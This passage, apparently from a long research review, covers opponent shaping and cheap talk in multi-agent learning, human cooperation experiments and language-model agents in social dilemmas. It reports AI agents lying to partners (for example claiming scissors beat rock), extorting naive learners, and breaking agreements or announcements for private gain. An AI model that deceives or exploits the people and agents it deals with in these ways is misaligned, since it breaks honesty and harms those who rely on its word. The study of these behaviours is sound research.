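| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Constant mutual defection would give each agent −2 and constant mutual cooperation −1, so LOLA agents with exact gradients achieved 94 per cent of the possible improvement. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both scores were better than those of two naive learners playing each other.

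In Coins, where the policies were neural networks, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. These LOLA agents had direct access to each other's parameters. When they had to infer each other's policies from actions instead, the share fell to about 60 per cent, which removed roughly two thirds of their improvement over naive learners.

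### Successors

LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. The later method M-FOS treats many episodes as one long game, in which the shaping agent learns by trial and error what its partner's learning leads to. This avoids the second derivatives that LOLA uses. The method in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also avoids them, and gives agents long histories in which they can detect how others are learning.

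Another successor, Advantage Alignment, makes a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour. Instead of reinforcing agent 1's action in proportion to its own advantage A₁, the method uses

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where the sum covers earlier steps k, A₂ is the action's advantage for agent 2, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum is positive if things have recently gone well for agent 1. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. If agent 1's sum is +2, the total is −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 and training reinforces cooperation. If the sum is −2, the total is −2.8 and training discourages it. With more agents, the extra term adds up the advantages of all the others, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent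 Shaping* (2026) explains.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most recent direct comparison with LOLA. In its method, DUOS, a separate network learns how to update the agent's policy after each match, rather than following a formula for shaping. Training rewards this network for the agent's return over 100 matches against partners that include naive learners and copies of itself. Once trained, DUOS needs only its own payoffs and the moves it has seen.

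Lee and colleagues ran tournaments in which each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds. Scores in the table range from 0 for the worst entrant in a game to 1 for the best, and exclude play between copies of the same method. SHAPER is a simplified relative of M-FOS, and LOLA had to infer its partner's policy from observed moves.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Mean |
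|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| LOLA | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

LOLA still performed well after nine years. It came second to DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma and beat it in the stag hunt, although DUOS played the stag hunt and chicken with a rule it had learned only in the prisoner's dilemma. DUOS improved more on LOLA in games between copies of the same agent. Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and in 99.8 per cent by the end. On a similar scale for these games, DUOS scored 1.00 and LOLA 0.43.

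This advantage has not carried over to more complex games. In Coins, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning and came third of five. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of the tournament because they could not reproduce its published results.

### From extortion to cooperation

An agent can shape a partner's learning without benefiting the partner. When DUOS played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds by the end and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. This time the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds, so its earlier cooperation came from the way DUOS had changed its own behaviour over time.

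Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Their shaper updated its policy only after five episodes, while its partner learned after each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1.00 each per round, but a shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The partner was thus much worse off than if both agents had been ordinary learners, whereas LOLA's naive partners had been better off. In the stag hunt, where the shaper gains nothing by exploiting its partner, one shaper raised both agents' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96.

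Two shapers can end up cooperating because each adapts to its partner, which lets the partner push it to cooperate more. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in stages in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They first trained an agent against many fixed strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, so that it learned to infer its partner's strategy and adapt within an episode. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by exploiting this adaptation. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

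In their main experiment, Weis and colleagues skipped these stages. Learners played half their episodes with random fixed strategies and half with another learner, without being told which was which. They learned to cooperate through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no LOLA term and no explicit model of a learning partner. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, both learners learned to defect, because agents that don't need to adapt during an episode give their partners no behavior to shape.

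### Why shaping can succeed where talk fails

A shaping agent changes what its partner gains by defecting. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), a player facing tit-for-tat who defects once and then cooperates gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. It gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so defecting lowers its total discounted reward if γ is above two thirds. A promise to cooperate doesn't change the 5 for defecting or the 3 for cooperating. A threat to retaliate is also cheap talk until the partner has reason to believe it, but a learner that has already lost reward after defecting doesn't need to be told about the retaliation.

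Repetition makes this possible but does not guarantee it. LOLA's extra term pushes agents towards reciprocity. The quantum-circuit learners described earlier had nothing in their training that did so, and they mostly defected. In a game played only once, agents have no earlier behaviour to reciprocate, so shaping would have to work through what they learn from one game to the next.

However, an agent does not learn what its partner knows just because cooperation is conditional. When the best action depends on private information, agents may need both messages and a reason to use them well.

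### Shaping agents that can talk

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained shaping agents in Trust-and-Split, a game of this kind. Two language-model agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. If their proposals total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to what each proposed. Both hands and proposals become public before the next round, which exposes any lie.

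With perfect cooperation, the agent with the winning hand takes all the coins, and each agent averages 50 a round. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5. An agent can't tell from its own hand who has won, so without messages any fixed division of the coins also averages 27.5.

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins, and they scored 27.5. Advantage Alignment raised the score to an average of 41.6 over eight runs. Two of those runs ended in greedy play, while the other six averaged about 46. In a separate comparison over three runs, removing only the shaping term from the full method reduced the score from about 41 to 29.

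The shaping agents were also hard to exploit. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards earned 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Shaping agents earned 26.2 against greedy agents, which earned 30.0. Piche and colleagues also trained a new self-interested agent against a frozen shaping agent, and the new agent learned to cooperate. When the same kind of agent was trained against a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort, it learned to lie, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock.

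This is good evidence that conditional cooperation can make honest messages useful. It doesn't show whether messages or shaping help more, because Piche and colleagues did not test shaping agents without a message channel in Trust-and-Split. They tested such agents in a related game, but there the agents could see each other's values. No published experiment appears to have compared all four conditions (messages only, shaping only, both, and neither) in one social dilemma.

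Models of others can also help an agent choose its messages. In Lin, Poupart and colleagues' *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a donor decides how much to give a recipient, who then sends a free signal about the donor that later partners can see. The learning agent models the others' policies from their public behaviour and uses these models to estimate how each gift and signal will affect its future rewards. The agent reached 99 per cent of the reward from full cooperation, while standard methods settled on the same gift or signal in every situation. The rest of the population followed fixed rules that already rewarded good reputations, so the agent did not have to get others to reciprocate in the first place.

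An agent can shape how another learns through messages alone. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) let a sender add messages to another agent's observations while that agent learned simple control tasks. The messages contained nothing the learner couldn't already see. Lu and colleagues proved that such messages have no effect on a learner that stores a separate entry for every situation and initially treats all messages alike. But they could speed up or disrupt learning in neural networks, where learning about one situation affects behaviour in others. The tasks had only one learner and no social dilemma, so the experiment doesn't show whether messages can teach an agent to reciprocate.

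### What shaping requires

LOLA needs the partner's payoffs and learning rule, as well as either its parameters or a good model of its policy. Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's advantages during training but not afterwards, and an independent competitor would have little reason to share them. DUOS has neither requirement when in use, but it needs many matches to influence its partner. A shaper has much less opportunity to influence partners that it meets only briefly or that have stopped learning.

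The methods vary widely in how much computation they need. Piche and colleagues note that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment took about 48 hours per run on one H100 processor in Trust-and-Split, the same as ordinary training. It was less reliable across models. All three runs with Olmo 3 7B, which used settings chosen for the original model, broke down into malformed text.

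Success also depends on the partner. In chicken, M-FOS, SHAPER and DUOS did not give way, so they mostly crashed. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, so they may have learned mainly to exploit. The agents that Eccles and colleagues trained likewise cooperated only while reciprocators were present.

Most of these tests involved two players, which makes it easy to direct a reward or punishment at the right agent. In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch in retaliation also harms neighbours that held back. Lee and colleagues name Cleanup and Harvest as future tests for DUOS, and Foerster and colleagues did not test LOLA in either game. The higher scores of MOA agents in Cleanup provide little evidence about opponent shaping, because those agents modelled their neighbours' actions, not how their neighbours learned.

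## Talk among people, and between people and learning machines

People respond to talk much more readily than trained agents, which often leave a message channel unused unless training rewards them for using it. Researchers have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more in social dilemmas when they can communicate. Newer experiments have paired people with learning algorithms that can also send messages.

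### How much talk helps people

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. His measure, d, is the difference between average cooperation with and without communication, divided by the standard deviation. This puts experiments with different payoffs on the same scale. The last column of the table translates d into a more familiar form, on the rough assumption that cooperation follows a bell curve in both groups.

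| Communication | d | People without communication who cooperate less than the average person with it |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.01 | 84% |
| Face-to-face | 1.21 | 89% |
| Written | 0.46 | 68% |

Written messages, the closest match to an agent's symbol channel, had less than half the effect of face-to-face discussion. People who meet also see each other's faces and know whom they are dealing with, so the larger effect probably comes from more than what they said. Communication helped more in larger groups. Talking before a repeated dilemma and talking during it had statistically similar effects.

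Self-interested players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should defect whatever they hear, so the theory predicts that talk has no effect. Some of Balliet's estimates come from repeated games, where talk could help self-interested players too. But *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results. For example, it predicted the wrong direction for the effect of monetary stakes.

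In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Aréchar, Dreber and colleagues studied repeated games with noise, where a player may defect by accident and can use a message to explain what she meant to do. Cheap talk increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high, but at first reduced it when they were lower.

### Why people keep promises

There are several explanations for why talk works better on people than the one-shot theory allows. The payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0) help show how the explanations differ. A player whose partner is sure to cooperate gains 2 points by defecting.

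- **Aversion to lying.** If breaking a promise feels as bad as losing more than 2 points, a player who has promised to cooperate will do so. This requires an actual promise, but it should work in writing and with a stranger.
- **Guilt.** A partner who cooperates and expects 3 points gets 0 if the player defects. A player who minds this disappointment at more than two thirds of a point for each point lost will cooperate. A promise matters here because it raises the partner's expectations.
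- **Group identity.** Conversation may make people care more about each other's earnings, as prosocial training does for agents. They could then cooperate without having promised anything.
- **Learning who will cooperate.** Some people want to cooperate as long as their partner does, and talk may help them recognise each other. It would not help purely self-interested players in a one-shot game.

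The evidence doesn't single out one of these explanations. Aversion to lying is clearly not a complete explanation. Jacob Crandall, who led the experiments with machines described below, told BYU News that about half of the people in them lied at some point.

Games between people and machines give some support to guilt as an explanation. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people expect an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, yet cooperate with it less and feel less guilty about exploiting it. This "machine penalty" is clearest in one-shot games without communication. A lack of trust can't explain the difference, since people expected similar behaviour from both partners. A weaker sense of group identity could, because people may not think of a machine as part of their own group.

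In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma used their partner's emotional expressions to identify cooperators. The expressions had no effect when the partner played an extortionate strategy, probably because people doubted that the expressions were genuine. Seeing a partner's expressions could help explain why face-to-face talk works better than writing, but so could group identity.

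Talk changes how attractive defecting is to people who dislike lying, feel guilt or care about their group, even though it changes nobody's earnings. In that sense, the term "cheap talk" fits their communication less well than that of an agent trained only on its own reward.

### A learning algorithm that talks

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested whether a learning algorithm could use cheap talk to cooperate with people. They first compared 25 existing algorithms in a wide range of two-player games. The best, S++, learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but S++ and people cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds when they played without messages. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either.

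S++ first computes a set of strategies, called experts, from a description of the game. Five of them each follow a particular compromise between the players, such as mutual cooperation or taking turns. Five more offer the same compromises but punish a partner who breaks the deal. The others include a strategy that maximises the payoff it can guarantee and a simple learner that responds to the partner's past behaviour.

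To choose among the experts, S++ compares what each could earn with an aspiration level α, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It drops the experts that fall short, follows one of the rest for m rounds and then updates α using its average payoff R over those rounds:

α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma above. S++ will then ignore mutual cooperation, which pays only 3, and may try to exploit its partner. If the partner retaliates, R is 1 and λᵐ is 0.5, α falls to 2.5 and mutual cooperation becomes acceptable.

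The punishing experts continue until the partner has earned less in total than it would have by keeping the deal. A partner who defects once gets 5 points instead of 3, and then at most 1 a round while S++ defects in return. If the partner gets 1 point in the first round of punishment, the total is 6, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. After a second round of punishment the total is at most 7, instead of 9, so the punishment ends.

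Crandall and colleagues then added messages and called the result S#. Each expert has its own rules for which sentences to send after which events. An expert that punishes defection begins by proposing a deal and threatening to punish the partner for breaking it. It praises the partner for keeping the deal and complains if the partner breaks it. If the partner has gained by defecting, S# announces the punishment, expresses pleasure while carrying it out, and afterwards says that it forgives the partner.

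S# also responds to messages. If the partner proposes a plan that could meet its aspiration level, S# considers only the experts consistent with that plan. A partner could exploit this by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# considers proposals less often from partners who don't follow through. It also stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals.

People and machines had to choose their messages from the same list of 19, according to *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the study. *Computers learn to cooperate better than humans* (2017), a news story reposted by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives "I accept your last proposal" and "You betrayed me" as examples. The designers had already linked each sentence to events in S#'s strategy, and people already understood the English, so the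 story is wrong to say that the machines had to learn what the sentences meant.

Under the rules of the game, S#'s messages were cheap talk. But its program generated them from the strategy it was following, so its actions usually matched its messages. S# didn't have to learn that honesty was in its interest, as a self-interested agent would.

### Cooperation with and without messages

In the final study, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a third game, Alternator, with each other and with S#. The players did not know how many rounds there would be, and the interface hid whether their partner was a person or a machine. When messages were allowed, each player sent theirs at the start of a round, before seeing the other's.

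Alternator tests whether players can take turns. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, a later study by Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), uses a version in which one player can get 100 while the other gets 40. Taking turns gives each an average of 70, but the player who gives way could get 70 instead of 40 that round by defecting, so she has to trust her partner to give way in return.

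Crandall and colleagues measured how often each pair reached the cooperative outcome, which they defined as the one that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone:

| Pair | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Cooperated infrequently | About twice as often |
| A person and S# | Cooperated infrequently | About twice as often |
| Two copies of S# | About as often as two people with messages | More often than any other pair |

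By the end of a game, two machines cooperated almost 100 per cent of the time, while people averaged about 60 per cent, according to the CSIRO story.

S# without messages is identical to S++, so comparing S# with S++ isolates the effect of talk better than comparing two separately trained agents would. Pairs that could talk reached two consecutive rounds of cooperation sooner. Both speaking and listening helped when S# played copies of itself.

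Two copies of S# without messages cooperated about as often as people who could talk, so a suitable strategy can achieve much of what talk does. Messages still helped the machines, which suggests that talk and strategy are partly complementary. The preprint stresses that S# works without "complex opponent modeling", although one of its experts learns from the partner's past behaviour.

People did worse than the machines partly because they broke promises. They also abandoned cooperation after it was established, which almost always reduced their own earnings. Crandall and colleagues estimated that two people would have done nearly as well as two copies of S# if they had avoided both mistakes. The estimate assumes that the rest of their behaviour would have stayed the same, which is uncertain because a player who never defects may be easier to exploit.

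The interface hid which players were machines, so the study can't show whether people would cooperate as much with a partner they knew was a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* therefore tests whether conversation in repeated games can overcome the machine penalty, which is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people.

### What people use talk for

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, looked more closely at what people say. In their game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. Players earn money for a valid set and lose money for an invalid one. They earn most by alternating who collects the most valuable set, but they can cooperate more safely by choosing less valuable sets that don't conflict.

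Ten pairs of people could talk freely, and another ten could not communicate. Over 15 rounds, people who could talk earned an average of $1.08 a round, compared with $0.67 for those who couldn't. Most pairs who couldn't talk still cooperated in the safer way, but none took turns at the most valuable set. So in this game, talk mainly helped people find a better way to cooperate.

The conversations had several uses. One pair needed to work out together that the best plan was to take turns with the most valuable set. Another pair discussed this plan, but the first player kept taking the most valuable set. The second player wondered aloud about retaliating. This threat was cheap talk, but she carried it out in the next round, which left both players without a valid set. After that they took turns.

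Without messages, pairs of S# machines often found the most profitable solution, but pairs of one person and one machine often failed to cooperate. Whiting and colleagues attribute these failures to people's greater concern about risk. A person who doesn't know whether their partner will return the favour may prefer the safer sets, while S# keeps trying for a higher payoff.

The wording of messages can also matter. Oudah and colleagues had 96 people play games with algorithms that differed in how they communicated. One followed the advice of Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, one belittled its partner, one reported facts without emotion, and one listened but never spoke. The most successful algorithm combined S#'s strategy with polite messages that explained what it was doing. When agents start with arbitrary symbols, their messages can be polite or insulting only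 after training gives them consequences.

### Being known without talking

People may also cooperate because others can see what they do. *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans* (2017) tested this while preventing people from learning about the payoffs or how others behaved. Telling people that their groupmates would be informed of their behaviour tripled their initial cooperation. They seem to have cooperated to encourage others to do the same.

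In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind compared people and trained agents in Clean Up. The 120 people played in groups of five, for seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see bars showing how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike and people saw only their own bar. Players had no message channel in either condition.

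The reinforcement learning agents received an added penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a much smaller one for cleaning more. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the agents' observations of each other's contributions.

| | People: identifiable | People: anonymous | Agents: identifiable | Agents: anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective reward | 1227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
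| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

People's scores are not comparable with the agents', because people had longer episodes and faster-growing apples. But within each group, being identifiable raised collective reward, by 25 per cent for people and 78 per cent for agents. Anonymous groups of people earned 80 per cent as much as identifiable ones, which is a substantial loss, but the researchers overstate it when they conclude that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation.

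Both people and agents took turns cleaning the river more when they were identifiable, and kept to separate parts of it less. Groups that took turns more also tended to earn more. Among people, turn-taking statistically accounted for about 29 per cent of the benefit of being identifiable. The researchers suggest that turn-taking is easy to learn because a player in the orchard sees a cleaner return and soon finds fewer apples. Players can coordinate this way by watching others, without sending messages.

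People also reported caring much more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, with an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8 when they weren't. This supports the idea that they wanted a good reputation. But players could also fine each other, and free-riders may have been easier to hold responsible when everyone could see who had cleaned. The study didn't test the two conditions without fines, so fear of punishment may also be part of the explanation.

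The incentives help explain why reputation might work where reassurance would not. When the other four players cooperated, a defector collected an average of 466 apples and a cooperator 372. When the other four defected, a cooperator collected 150 and a defector 110. So people's motive for defecting was greed rather than fear, as Guo and colleagues found for trained agents. Reputation can counter greed by giving free-riders something to lose.

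The experiments with S# and Clean Up suggest that talk and being identifiable can each help without the other, but they do not show how much each contributes when people have both. The interface hid S#'s identity, but each player had the same partner throughout and could remember whether that partner had kept its word. Players in the Clean Up study had no channel for messages, so promises cannot explain the effect of being identifiable. A direct test would use the same game and give some groups messages, some identities, some both and some neither.

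### What carries over to trained agents

S#'s rules about when to speak and whom to believe don't depend on English. An agent could announce its plan in any symbols its partner understood. It could also pay less attention to partners who broke their word, and repeated play would then give both agents a reason to be honest. But S# and its human partners shared a vocabulary from the first round, so they avoided the joint exploration problem that stops many trained agents from ever using a channel.

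Norms about promises carry over to learning agents even less directly. A self-interested agent feels no guilt or aversion to lying unless training gives it an equivalent. Designers can program an agent to tell the truth, as in S#, or give it a concern for reputation by penalising it for contributing less than its group, as in Clean Up. Either approach may produce cooperation that looks human, but it builds in the motive that self-interested agents lack, so it does not explain how they would acquire it.

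Anonymity may also affect some trained agents more than others. The Clean Up researchers expect it not to matter for agents with an influence reward, because the reward does not depend on recognising individuals. This is plausible when agents influence each other through actions, but less clear when they do so through messages. Jaques and colleagues argued that speakers stay reliable because listeners stop responding to those that mislead them, and a listener can do this selectively only if it can tell speakers apart. Hiding who sent each symbol would test whether their communicating agents rely on reputation.

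## Cheap talk between language-model agents

Language models start with a shared language, which most trained agents have to invent. A model can interpret "I will cooperate this round" before it has played any games, so two models do not face the joint exploration problem. However, the listener may still doubt the message, or the speaker may go back on it.

It is much less clear whether the agents' promises are credible. A model can easily write a fluent promise, and training on human text does not guarantee that its next action will match. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that models cannot keep because their deployment gives them no means of doing so.

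Messages can raise a group's score by passing on private information, settling which of several workable outcomes to play, or carrying promises that the speakers keep. With language models, the score may also rise because extra text in the prompt makes a model's behaviour more consistent, whatever the text is about. Most of the experiments below used small models or models that now have successors, so their exact rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

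### Messages and steadier play

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken or Harmony, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. In half of the games, each copy sent one sentence before every round.

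The main measure was how often a model changed its action from one round to the next. Averaged over all the games and six ways of describing them, this fell from 63.8 per cent without messages to 18.9 per cent with them. The table shows the rates for three of the games:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: silent, talking | Stag hunt: silent, talking | Harmony: silent, talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2%, 13.1% | 93.3%, 10.1% | 99.8%, 9.3% |
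| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2%, 23.6% | 80.5%, 14.7% | 92.7%, 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0%, 21.5% | 16.7%, 11.5% | 13.4%, 11.0% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3%, 35.5% | 25.1%, 24.6% | 27.9%, 24.1% |

Most of the average effect comes from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they usually switched between cooperating and defecting every round, often in step with their partner. This is a poor strategy in Harmony, where two constant cooperators get 5 each per round and two players who alternate in step average 2.5. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may alternate because they tend to avoid repeating their last action. If so, the results without messages reflect a quirk of small models more than how they respond to a social dilemma.

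Cheap talk raised mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. But cooperation also rose in Harmony, where neither greed nor fear gives players a reason to defect. Talk made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, all involving Gemma or Falcon in a social or team setting.

To measure what the messages contributed, the researchers replayed recorded games with a different latest message and recalculated the model's action probabilities. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Qwen's own message, presented as the partner's, reduced it by 13.1 points. Unrelated text reduced it by 7.4 points, but increased it by 8.2 points when presented as the partner's message. Qwen therefore responded to what its partner seemed to be saying, but the content did not have to come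 from the partner. However, two copies of the same model may write similar messages anyway.

For Falcon, unrelated text worked about as well as the partner's message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message made almost no difference, so Granite's large improvement probably came from earlier messages or from writing its own messages. A steadier policy explains these results better than shared information or kept promises.

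### Agreeing on an outcome

In the stag hunt, players who want to cooperate mainly need to know that the others will too. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a four-player version with a different model as each player: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody cooperated without messages. When each player could send one word, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent. In groups made up of two same-family pairs, cooperation was already 52.2 per cent without messages and rose to 100 per cent with one word. A later paper on negotiation quotes 48.3 per cent for a one-word channel in this line of work, so the size of the effect may depend on the version of the experiment.

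Here the players fairly clearly used talk to select an equilibrium. They had no private information to share, and a player who expects everyone else to hunt stag has no reason to break her word. People respond similarly to a short exchange with a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, one conversation with a chatbot before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised people's cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent.

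Madmoun and Lahlou compared talk with a curriculum, in which the models played a series of games and received lessons from each one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the lessons, and the researchers added them to later prompts without retraining the models. The series ended with a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. Models that had gone through the full curriculum earned 153.6 tokens, 27.4 per cent less than the 211.7 earned by models that had played only the last game. When empty advice such as "Consider your options carefully" replaced the lessons, the models earned 251.1. The lessons therefore lowered earnings, apparently because they carried over pessimism from short games in which defecting earns more.

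The comparison overstates the benefit of talk, however, because the headline results come from different games. When Madmoun and Lahlou added messages to the public goods game, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but average payoffs fell by 31 per cent, from 184.4 to 127.5, a slightly larger loss than with the curriculum. They attribute the loss to agents exploiting and punishing others that had signalled they would cooperate.

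These games multiplied contributions by 1.6. Talk worked best with a multiplier of 4, where it raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and payoffs from 457.9 to 480.0. In a standard public goods game, four players split the multiplied pool equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each token she contributes when the multiplier is 1.6. She gets back the whole token when it is 4, which removes the temptation to free-ride.

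Cooperation also depends on who hears the message. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compared groups of models from the Claude, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, among others. Average cooperation was 59 per cent in silence, 92 per cent when the agents could address the whole group, and 70 per cent when they could send only private messages. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5 per cent) than in silence (55.5 per cent). The paper attributes the difference between public and private messages to private channels allowing side deals and public statements creating norms that the agents then follow. Public messages also give everyone the same expectation, which a group needs to settle on one outcome. Even so, Qwen reached only 62 per cent with full communication and sometimes lied while defecting.

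### Bargaining over scarce resources

Agents need to communicate more when they also have private goals. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tests two agents that buy materials such as wood and stone from a shared supply to complete projects, with each agent's projects hidden from the other. Each agent can send up to five messages before both submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any material, both get nothing. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and included only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

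They varied how far the projects conflicted by comparing the best joint reward with the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the supply to itself. At a ratio of 0.5, two agents that could each earn 100 alone can earn only 100 between them. Efficiency in the table is the pair's reward as a share of the best possible:

| Ratio | Efficiency: silent, talking | Rounds within the supply: silent, talking |
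|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong conflict) | 18.0%, 63.2% | 21.8%, 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0%, 75.3% | 33.0%, 81.2% |
| 1.0 (no conflict) | 56.8%, 87.2% | 61.5%, 91.2% |

Nearly all of the gain from talk came from avoiding collisions. Under strong conflict, talking pairs stayed within the supply three times as often as silent pairs. In those rounds, their reward was only a little higher, at about 91 per cent of the best reward compared with about 83 per cent for silent pairs (18.0 divided by 21.8).

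To avoid a collision, the agents have to choose compatible purchases and then keep to them. They often failed at the second step. Yao and colleagues used another model to label the transcripts, and its labels agreed moderately well with people's. According to these labels, agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and in 41.7 per cent of the rounds in which purchases exceeded the supply.

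The transcripts show two versions of this failure. In one, an agent proposes a split, then works out its purchases from scratch without referring to the proposal. In the other, the partner accepts a proposal and the proposer then switches to a plan that would give it a higher payoff. A written record of the deal might help when an agent forgets its proposal, but it would not help when the agent gains by breaking the deal. The first version also qualifies the claim that a common language solves the problem of meaning, because the models understood each other's sentences but did not reliably use the agreed plan when making their decisions.

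Pairs were also uneven at improving on earlier rounds. After exceeding the supply, they almost never repeated the same purchases, and 83.3 per cent of the following rounds earned something. But when a round had gone tolerably but could have gone better, they made exactly the same purchases again 29.2 per cent of the time. Pairs steadily took turns getting the larger reward over four rounds in only 2.2 per cent of games, although this would have suited the scenarios with conflict. Talk helped people find that solution in Whiting and colleagues' block game.

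### Broken announcements

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models act on their public announcements. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, and versions of Qwen3 with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Each model read the rules of a one-shot game, its own announcement and the other players' announcements, then chose an action to maximise its payout. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for the smaller Qwen3 to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

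The average overstates how often models betray each other, because some of the announcements were ones that nobody should keep. The researchers assigned every possible combination of announcements instead of letting the models write their own. In one game, three players fish a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. If all three have announced that they will catch four, a player who takes only one breaks her word but saves everyone's catch.

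Models broke an announcement 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when they could gain only by harming the group. The second figure is the better measure of promise-breaking in the ordinary sense. Most of the models' written reasoning did not mention that they were breaking an announcement, which is less surprising given that they had not made the announcements themselves.

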